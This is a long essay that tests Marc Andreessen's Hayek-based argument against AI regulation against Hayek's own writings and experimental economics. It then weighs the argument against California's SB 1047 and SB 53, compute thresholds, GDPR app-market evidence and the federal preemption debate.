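# Marc Andreessen's Hayekian Argument Against AI Regulation

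## What Andreessen claims and what Hayek argued

Marc Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994 and, with Ben Horowitz, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. The firm has large holdings in AI companies. On October 16, 2023, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a text of about 5,000 words in which he credits technology and free markets with nearly all human progress and attacks the ideas he thinks hold them back.

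Andreessen's economic argument draws on Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), the Austrian-born Nobel laureate who argued that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among many people, and that no single person or office can gather them. Hayek used this difficulty, known as the knowledge problem, to argue against central planning, in which one authority directs production according to a single ranking of goals. The main question is whether the same argument holds when opponents of AI regulation apply it to safety tests, licences and other duties that a government might place on AI developers.

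Andreessen does not necessarily speak for his firm, a16z. The firm hosts the manifesto on its website, with a notice that posts there express the views of individual staff and not of the firm. a16z made its own arguments when it fought California's AI safety bill in 2024.

### The manifesto

Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". Prices carry information about supply and demand, and entrepreneurs treat a high price as an opportunity to produce more and drive it down. He then cites Hayek, whose knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system". Andreessen writes that all actual information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer, while the center "knows nothing". He later lists local knowledge among his values, explaining it as "the people with actual information making decisions" and contrasting it with "playing God".

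Knowledge alone would not keep a seller honest, so Andreessen adds market discipline. A seller whose buyers stay away must improve or leave the market. Without that pressure, he writes, "there is no limit to how crazy things can get". He also flatly asserts that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels."

Andreessen's comments on AI are brief and extreme. He sees it as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people "is a form of murder". He counts the deaths caused by delaying useful AI but leaves out those that dangerous AI might cause by arriving early.

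Andreessen lists among his enemies the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should guard against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. He writes that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. The remark about fire is a fair criticism of the strictest version, which requires an inventor to prove safety first. It is a much weaker criticism of a rule that requires a developer to run a test and report the result.

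Andreessen does not name an AI law, or a bill he wants to stop, in any of this. As Fortune (2023) observed, he mentions regulation only once, in a line that calls "corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" the enemy. Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage, is a real worry about AI rules. But it is a worry about motives, and Hayek's was about knowledge, which even an incorruptible official can lack.

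### Hayek's tin market

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that everybody plans and that the dispute is over who should do it. Either one authority directs the whole economy under "one unified plan", or many people each make their own plans and compete. He thought the system that works better is the one that makes fuller use of what people already know.

Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is ordinary. A shipper makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent knows of temporary opportunities. Nobody can send such knowledge to a central office as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. So the "man on the spot" has to decide, even though he knows very little about the rest of the economy.

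Hayek's answer is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose a new use for tin is found, or a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Tin users see the higher price and use less, without needing to know which event caused it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so people who use those substitutes also economize, and the adjustment spreads to goods that seem unrelated to tin. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

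Andreessen's claim that the center "knows nothing" is stronger than what Hayek argued, and the difference matters for AI. Hayek conceded that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command scientific knowledge. He added that somebody must still choose the experts, and that science is only a small part of what an economy runs on.

The concession bears on what an AI regulator would have to know. Experts can investigate whether a model can walk a novice through making a pathogen, because that depends on how a kind of system behaves. But an official who tried to decide how ten thousand different offices should use the same model would need to know each office's circumstances, which would put him in the position of Hayek's planner. AI companies hold much of the evidence about dangerous behavior, but they can hand over test results on request, while a shipper can't hand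 over his practical knowledge of the docks in the same way.

### Facts that nobody has yet

In the tin example, somebody already knows about the closed mine. Hayek went further in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture that Marcellus Snow translated into English in 2002. He describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including which things are worth producing. Competition is worth having only because its results are unpredictable, he argues, just as nobody would hold a sporting contest if they knew the winner in advance. He adds that its benefits come partly from disappointing people.

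This is the better source for the "discovery machine", and it makes a better argument about AI, since no one, including the developers, can list in advance what a new model will be good for. Hayek also warned that discovery stops when a majority can keep a few people from experimenting. He had poor countries in mind, where most of the possibilities were still unexplored, but the warning fits a young technology at least as well.

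Hayek also concedes in the lecture that the merits of competition can never be verified in the cases where they matter. To measure how well competition uncovered the relevant facts, an observer would have to know those facts already, and then nobody would need the competition. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition do better than societies that don't, and he thought the history of civilization "emphatically" shows that they do. Even if he was right, comparing whole societies is a poor way to judge one testing requirement in one industry, especially when the successful market societies also regulate medicines and aircraft.

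Hayek also says in his lecture that it is unfair to judge the market against an ideal nobody can reach, and that it should be compared with what some other available method would achieve. His example of a worse method is an economy in which only those with the authorities' permission may produce a good. This is a form of licensing, and the remark is the closest either text comes to an argument against licensing AI developers. Hayek's standard applies to supporters of AI rules who compare real companies with an all-knowing regulator, and also to opponents who compare real regulators with a market whose customers spot every hazard.

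### Smith's experiments

The economist Vernon Smith found Hayek's pessimism about testing baffling, because he had been running such tests for years. Smith (1962) divided his subjects at random into buyers and sellers. Each buyer received a private card showing the most he could pay for one unit of a fictitious good, and each seller received a private card showing his cost. In the version that became standard, the double auction, buyers and sellers both call out prices and anyone may accept. A buyer earns the number on his card minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus his cost. Since the experimenter wrote all the cards, he can calculate the price at which supply meets demand and the largest total gain possible from trade. The market's efficiency is the share of that gain the traders capture.

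In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982), Smith reviewed the evidence on what he called the "Hayek hypothesis", roughly that private information plus a market's trading rules are enough to produce efficient, competitive results. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2010) report in *Markets as economizers of information* that he found the evidence consistent with the hypothesis in all three double-auction environments that experimenters had studied, and that he left open whether markets outside the laboratory would do as well.

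Later work mostly supports him. *Testing the boundaries of the double auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) describes six sessions that Smith ran with Arlington Williams. Each had only four buyers and four sellers, and the traders completed every worthwhile trade in 28 of 30 periods. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, reviews experiments that John List ran at sports-memorabilia conventions, with real dealers as sellers and visitors as buyers. Efficiency averaged 90% over 90 sessions. Nobody directed these markets, and each trader knew only his own value or cost.

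The same literature also contains evidence against the claim that markets prevent cartels. When Kimbrough and Smyth let traders gain by holding units back, prices drifted away from the competitive level. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe another experiment in which four sellers could meet privately beforehand, and some of them colluded successfully and left the market as a whole worse off. Only a few companies build frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so collusion among them is a realistic possibility.

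Smith's experiments also leave Hayek's larger claim untested. Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, show how the claim changed when it was brought into the laboratory. Hayek wrote of facts that no single mind can know, whereas Smith tested facts that the traders need not know but the experimenter does, having written them on the cards. The results therefore support the tin example, in which people make use of scattered information, but provide little evidence about the discovery of things nobody knew. The experiments also don't compare markets with government. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues concede that this is the comparison Hayek cared about and that it is hard to stage.

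Smith opened his 1982 paper by complaining that economists had endorsed coercion on the basis of an "untested theorem" that markets fail when trades have side effects on others. That complaint may have been fair, but auctions of fictitious goods don't test the theorem either, because the trades affect nobody outside the room.

### From planners to regulators

With its missing steps filled in, the case against AI regulation runs as follows:

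1. The facts needed to develop and use AI well lie scattered among many developers and users, and some of them nobody knows yet.
2. No central authority can gather the scattered facts or predict the unknown ones.
3. Competition under market discipline uses and finds such facts better than any attainable alternative.
4. A regulator who sets advance rules for AI, meaning legal duties that apply before any harm has occurred, needs the same facts as a central planner.
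5. The benefits that advance rules would block are larger than the harms they would prevent.
6. Therefore governments should not impose advance rules on AI.

Hayek argued for the first three premises, about economies in general. Andreessen asserts something close to the fifth when he equates delay with murder. He never argues for the fourth, the step from "planners fail" to "regulators fail". Instead, he lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" alongside "de-growth" as names for a campaign of demoralization, traces many of the ideas behind it to Communism, and a few lines later names central planning as an enemy. A reader may come away feeling that safety testers and Soviet planners do the same kind of work. A friendly review, the CGO's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, credits Andreessen with having "properly" recited "the incantations" about the limits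 of central control.

The political scientist Henry Farrell criticizes Andreessen's manifesto in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), where he counts 113 uses of "we believe" and calls the manifesto "an apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". Farrell's title uses Hayek's own words against Andreessen, who admires Hayek. Hayek used "the religion of the engineers" as a chapter heading for the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, French enthusiasts for the scientific organization of society, whom he describes in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948) as the founders of modern socialism.

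Farrell's comparison has some merit. Andreessen promises that for any real-world problem "we can invent technology that will solve it", and someone already sure that the answer is more technology has little use for a procedure whose results nobody can predict. But Farrell is criticizing Andreessen's temperament. A person with no faith in progress could still believe that regulators know too little, so the criticism weakens Andreessen's claim to follow Hayek more than it weakens the case against AI regulation.

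James Pethokoukis, who had just published a techno-optimist book, *The Conservative Futurist*, defended Andreessen in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). He argues that technical progress raises productivity, which drives growth, which raises incomes. He quotes Paul Krugman and Gregory Mankiw's textbook to show that this is ordinary economics and not a libertarian eccentricity, and he is right. He also quotes the "discovery machine" passage with approval. But his defence does not address the fourth premise, and he himself gives government a large role in funding research that businesses tend to neglect.

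Andreessen writes that his own camp places the burden of proof on "the defender of stasis", while the opposing camp places it on the risk taker. That may be a more candid account of the dispute over AI than the knowledge problem is. If neither the developer nor the regulator knows whether a new model is dangerous, Hayek's argument doesn't settle which of them has to show what.

Hayek's view on the fourth premise differed from Andreessen's. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his popular attack on central planning, he objects to planning that replaces competition. In the same discussion, he accepts laws that ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, limit working hours, or require sanitary arrangements. These laws restrict how people may produce, but he thought them compatible with competition as long as they bind all potential producers equally and are not used to control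 prices or quantities indirectly. He grants that they raise costs, but says they may still be worthwhile, depending on whether the gain exceeds the cost in each case.

Hayek also names harms that prices miss: the effects of deforestation, of some farming methods, and of smoke and noise from factories. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. In the tin market, if a smelter poisons a river and pays nothing to the people downstream, tin stays cheap, and every user who responds sensibly to the price uses too much of it. The price system then spreads misleading information as efficiently as it spread the news of the closed mine. Hayek concluded that such cases need some form of regulation other than the price mechanism, but that this is no reason to suppress competition where it can work. Liability,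 a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, can put some of the missing cost back into the price, but only up to what the company can pay.

Hayek distinguished between directing people and setting general rules. He compared it to the difference between ordering people where to drive and giving them a highway code. An official who bans a poison from bread has to know that it is poisonous, but not how many loaves each town will want on Tuesday, which is the kind of knowledge a central planner needs and can't get. So by Hayek's own account, premise 4 is false as a general statement.

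A narrower objection survives, which is that an official deciding whether a rule is worthwhile has to estimate what it will prevent, and products that never appear are missing from his figures. Hayek's 1968 lecture gives good grounds to expect that he will undercount them. With AI he also has to guess at harms that have not happened yet, which was not true of arsenic. The Hayekian remedy for such ignorance is trial and error, which works well when the people who run the trial suffer the consequences of its errors, but if a model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers them.

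The objection also applies more strongly to some rules than to others. A rule that requires every developer of a comparable model to test for a particular danger resembles the precautions Hayek accepted, and the argument about it is over costs. A licensing office that picks who may build such models is much closer to the permission system in his lecture, because the office would choose in advance who gets to make the discoveries.

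## Rules set before harm appears: California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against disasters that no AI model had yet caused. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, a16z campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Because it never took effect, nobody can observe how it would have worked, but its text shows how much an official would have needed to know to apply it, which is the subject of premise 4.

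### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that adapted a covered model through further training took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

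The bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime when a human did it. It included other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

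Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and up to 30% for later violations.

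SB 1047 would have let developers release models without an official's approval, so it was not the permission system Hayek warned about. Each developer would have written its own protocol, and a court judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have compared that protocol with those of its competitors. In Andreessen's phrase, "the people with actual information" would have decided how to test. The state would still have made some decisions that required foresight. An agency would have issued auditing rules and safety guidance, and from 2027 it would have revised the computing threshold every year, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

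### a16z's objections and the governor's

In June 2024, Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, attacked an earlier draft of the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Midha (2024) argued that the bill would make developers prove that nobody could misuse their models, which is impossible. The final text required only reasonable care against unreasonable risk. He had a better point about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to modify. The bill called for the original developer to anticipate dangerous modifications, but developers have little control over what strangers do with published weights.

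Midha wanted lawmakers to target misuse and place "zero liability at the model layer", which became a16z's regular position. In the podcast *Who Should Regulate AI, and How?* (Audible), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and his colleague Jai Ramaswamy argued that exemptions for startups fail because they are based on training cost and computing power.

Newsom agreed with part of this. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill considered a model's size and cost but not whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for "proactive guardrails". His complaint about small models suggests a law that covers more developers, which a16z strongly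 opposed.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law's main duties require advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and the law also protects whistleblowers. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

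SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million cost test, the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It still sets rules before harm appears, but most of them require companies to disclose what they know.

### The argument for waiting

A year before the bill passed, Andreessen argued against acting early. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the fear that AI will kill everyone unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He accepts that AI will help bad people do bad things, but says that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that if someone identifies a new bad use, "we ban that use".

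He also asks how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. For a particular model, the obvious way to find out is to test it, which SB 1047 would have required. His appeal to existing law also has a gap, because prosecutors can charge a person who uses a model to attack a power grid but can't charge a model that does it on its own. The bill's clause on models acting with little oversight was written for that case.

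Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, argued that regulation should come when something happens that needs it. He was criticizing the Biden administration's approach to AI on the firm's podcast *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), in remarks that Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt quote at length. He compared regulating AI in anticipation to expecting somebody to build an uncontrollable 500-mile-an-hour car and deciding to "just outlaw cars now".

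SB 1047 outlawed nothing in advance and was closer to a law requiring the builders of the very fastest cars to test the brakes. The history of the car also gives little support for waiting. Congress introduced federal safety standards in 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. The country survived that delay because car deaths come a few at a time and each crash leaves evidence about how to prevent the next.

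Martin Casado, another a16z partner, gives the most careful version of the argument. In *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, Casado (2024) asks lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems, and to make new kinds of rules only once they understand it. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-2 was widely called too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also says that the deepfakes people feared in the 2024 presidential election had no meaningful effect.

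These were false alarms, and anyone proposing AI rules should have to explain them. But they are evidence about models from 2024 and earlier, and Casado's standard doesn't specify who will gather evidence about later ones. The computer scientist Dawn Song also thought that many AI bills were rushed. Fortune (2024) reports that she wanted more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and better monitoring of harms after release. Companies won't always volunteer such information, so a government that takes Casado's advice may need a rule set in advance, roughly like SB 53, to get it.

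*The Little Tech Agenda* makes a different argument from these, though people often group them together. It argues that big companies use regulation to shut out startups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). The essay has only one line on AI regulation and doesn't mention unknowable risks. Its warning fits SB 1047 badly, since few startups spend $100 million on computing for one model, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill.

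### The 10^26 threshold

The opponents' best evidence came two years after the veto. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. A user of the forum LessWrong noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that Kaplan had said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10^26 operations.

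Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation because of it, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25, and it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

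In 2024 Midha correctly predicted that better algorithms would soon let models match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations while using far less computing. But he wrongly concluded that the threshold would therefore come to cover small developers, because a model that needs less computing falls below the threshold. Cheaper computing could have let small developers exceed 10^26 operations, but the $100 million test would then have exempted them.

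A lower threshold brings back the worry about startups. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which used 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he later put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, unless he meant only the very largest models. A low threshold can cover a startup whose model is inefficient but harmless, and raising it misses dangerous models that are efficient.

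So a fixed count of operations is a bad long-term measure of danger. The legislature mistakenly assumed that computing power would keep tracking models' ability. This is not an argument against advance rules in general, because a law can use other measures. SB 53 already uses revenue to decide who bears the heavier duties. Anthropic's draft bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion in damage* (2026).

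Anthropic knew the missing number but kept it private because AI companies treat such figures as commercial secrets. A law could have required the company to report it on a single form, so the fact was also not scattered in Hayek's sense.

SB 1047 included a way to correct the threshold, but it was defective because the agency could lower the number of operations and not the $100 million cost. At the same prices, a model trained with a tenth of the computing costs about a tenth as much, so an efficient model would have been exempt under the cost test however low the agency set the number of operations.

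Counting operations is a crude measure, but anyone with the records can do it, and a developer can find out before training whether the law will apply. Judging whether a finished model threatens 50 lives is much harder, and two competent testers may disagree. This is a difficulty for supporters of AI rules, because a legislature that stops using the count has to trust somebody's judgement, and the Hayekian objection is stronger against judgement than against counting.

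### The apps that never appeared

Rules set before harm appears can also do damage that nobody sees, as one would expect from Hayek's discovery argument. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It imposed a long list of requirements on companies that handle Europeans' personal data, whether or not those companies had ever harmed anyone.

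In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and compared how many entered and left before and after the GDPR took effect. About a third of available apps left the store. In the quarters that followed, the number of new apps fell by half.

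Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts removes some future hits along with the bad apps. To estimate the loss, Janssen and her co-authors modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, then compared the market's long-run state with and without the GDPR. In the model, total app use and consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, were both about a third lower with the law.

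Unlike the laboratory auctions, the study provides evidence about products that nobody had made yet. Even for apps, that evidence is limited because the store served the whole world and European rules reached many developers outside Europe, which left no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the store around the same time could account for part of the fall. The study also doesn't put a value on the privacy that people gained, so it can't show whether the GDPR was worthwhile.

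The result applies well to some AI rules but poorly to SB 1047. Apps are cheap to develop, thousands of people try it, and a few weeks of legal work can end a project. A law that imposed paperwork on everyone who builds a product on top of an AI model would burden the same kind of people and could easily have the same effect. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing alone, and the price of an audit is unlikely to decide whether a company starts such a project. The main exception is open models. If the bill had persuaded a large developer to keep its weights private, thousands of small developers who might have built on them would have lost that option, and no count of companies covered by the law would have included them.

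### Errors that cannot be undone

Horowitz's advice to regulate when something happens assumes there will be time to do it. Trial and error works well when errors are small enough to survive and can be corrected. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, customers complain and the company fixes it or loses them. A company can also withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers. It can't withdraw published or stolen weights, or recall a pathogen. Waiting is therefore riskiest with open models, which a16z defends most warmly.

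Ignorance about the future doesn't favour either side as much as Andreessen and Horowitz suppose. The economist Ulrich Witt, in *Innovations, Externalities and the Problem of Economic Progress* (1996), stressed that an innovation affects people who had no part in it, in ways nobody can foresee, so we can't assume the result will be progress. If we can't predict what AI will be good for, we also can't predict that its harms will arrive slowly enough to regulate one by one.

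Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and agrees that delaying technology does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the best direction. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as protection against pandemics and more secure software. He treats AI as a special case because it could create minds more capable than ours and might end in human extinction.

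This exposes a limit of the discovery procedure. Competition reveals what buyers will pay for, and few will pay extra for a stranger's safety. Andreessen also wants AI put to work in cyberdefence and biological defence, so he and Buterin agree about more than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagree about whether defence will keep up if nobody slows or steers the offence. Buterin's approach has its own knowledge problem, because someone has to decide which technologies are defensive, and a program that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

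The usual reply is that delay also causes deaths. Andreessen called it murder, and Casado supports the argument with examples of cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Suppose, generously, that AI could prevent every road death worldwide, about 1.2 million a year, and that a safety rule delayed this by a full year. Human extinction would kill some 8 billion people, so a rule meant to prevent it would save more lives than the delay lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 7,000. Someone who thinks the risk is real and the rule is at all effective will find a reduction of that size easy to believe.

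For smaller disasters, the same calculation favours Andreessen. If a model could kill at most 10,000 people, a year's delay that did that much harm would be indefensible even if it removed the danger completely. Much of what SB 1047 counted as critical harm was on this smaller scale. But the bill required tests and safeguards that might delay a release by weeks, and it would not have applied to driving systems or diagnostic tools below its thresholds. The calculation also depends on how much a given test lowers the risk. Nobody had measured that when California voted, and neither side could have learned it by waiting without testing any models.

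## Who decides: federal power over state laws and model releases

Other legislators kept proposing AI laws after Newsom's veto. They proposed more than 1,200 in 2025 and passed more than 180, according to the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. Opponents of these laws sought federal preemption, in which federal law replaces or blocks state law. Seeking preemption is awkward for anyone who dislikes central authority on principle, because it means asking one government to overrule fifty smaller ones. In June 2026 the federal government also showed that it could take a model off the market within hours.

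### What the states would keep

In December 2025, a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The firm wants Congress to take the lead on how developers build models, because models cross state lines, and states to police harmful uses within their borders. States would still enforce their criminal laws and laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health. Their courts would still hear tort claims, which are private suits for damages. States might also take the lead on insurance and education.

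a16z suggests a short federal list of facts for developers of the more powerful models to publish, such as who built the model, what it is for and which languages it supports. SB 53 requires much more. The facts on a16z's list would not show the public whether a model could help someone make a weapon, though the firm suggests that a federal office could test for such abilities.

The same month, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, Congress had already failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, so Trump used his executive powers. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to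 identify "onerous" state laws and to make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these measures rely on lawsuits and financial pressure. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that exempts state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

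In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). States would keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, control over their own use of AI, and "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it, or penalize developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. The ban on penalties comes close to the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha wanted in 2024, and seems to go further than a16z's roadmap.

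"General applicability" could be a narrow category, because lawyers sometimes use the phrase for laws that don't single out a particular field, as Kraus (2026) notes in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*. Under that definition, a state could enforce its ordinary fraud law against an AI company, but a child-safety law written for chatbots might be preempted, even though the December order had told the drafters to spare such laws. Kraus also thinks SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework is a more likely target for preemption than its duty to report incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* is favorable overall but criticizes the White House for proposing no transparency or safety-testing duties for frontier developers.

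Congress has not enacted any of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is stricter on audits than California's SB 53, which does not require them. By September, Senate negotiators were considering preemption, a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

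Anyone who sought lighter rules from the federal government may get one burdensome federal rule instead. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is possible. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

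### Fifty laboratories

Andreessen writes that the center "knows nothing", yet his firm wants the federal government to overrule the states, which are closer to the people. Perault says in a16z's podcast *Who Regulates AI?* that the firm supported the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Congress has used preemption to free a market before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reduced federal control of fares and routes and barred the states from imposing their own controls. But as the Institute for Law & AI points out, that law covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services", whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws on nearly every kind of AI model and system.

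The case for leaving the states alone is itself Hayekian. Nobody knows which AI rules work, so it makes sense to let fifty legislatures try different ones and copy what succeeds. Colorado passed a law requiring annual impact assessments from businesses that use AI in decisions about hiring, lending or housing. By April 2026 the law had still not taken effect, and Kraus thought the state would probably amend it. If Congress had passed the same law, the whole country would have had to wait for the correction. a16z accepts the general idea, and its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* calls states "laboratories" for policy experiments.

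But a state's experiment with AI law is only useful if its effects stay within the state. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training can bind a company in Texas and change what its customers in Montana get, though those customers can't vote out a Californian legislator. Frazier compares this to cars, saying that California may set its own speed limits but that letting it redesign the engine would cause "nationwide chaos". Courts may agree with him in some cases, since the Constitution restricts state laws that reach beyond the state's borders. *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that this limit gets too little attention in the AI debate.

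This is a16z's reply to the charge of inconsistency. It is a good reply, but it doesn't justify a moratorium, because the vast majority of state AI bills, as Frazier says on the same podcast, are narrow and deal with local concerns. His car example is also weaker than it sounds. For decades California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country, with federal permission, and carmakers built cars that met them.

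A single national rule is most useful when one state forbids what another requires, because that conflict is much harder for a company to handle than overlapping requirements. If five states require safety reports, for example, a company can write one report that satisfies the strictest of them.

a16z makes its own version of the knowledge argument in a16z's *The Evidence Gap*, this time about judges. A judge who has to weigh a state law's benefits against its burden on interstate commerce "almost never" has the data to do it well. That is probably true. But a Congress that blocks state laws before they take effect has even less data, and it also prevents anyone from collecting more.

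### Hayek on federations

In his 1939 essay *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (FEE, 2017), Hayek considered how to divide economic power between states and a union. He described a federation of nations with some common legal rules and free movement of people, goods and money. Such a union would limit what its members could do, because capital would leave a state that taxed it heavily, and cheaper goods would enter a state that propped up the price of its own products.

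Hayek welcomed this. He argued that when a state closes itself off economically, its inhabitants acquire a common interest that conflicts with the interests of people elsewhere, and that this is not "a natural or inevitable thing" (Cafe Hayek, *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, 2021). But he did not want the union to take over every power its members lost, because central planning needs broad agreement about goals, which is less likely in a large and varied population than in a small one. He concluded that the union should be able to stop states from interfering with the economy in certain ways without necessarily being able to interfere in their place, so some powers would disappear.

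This is a better defence of preemption than the one a16z offers. A supporter of Hayek can favour preemption without contradiction, because Congress can stop Colorado from telling a Denver bank how to use AI without knowing how the bank should use it. The White House takes much the same approach in its March framework. It wants to bar states from regulating AI development and also asks Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator.

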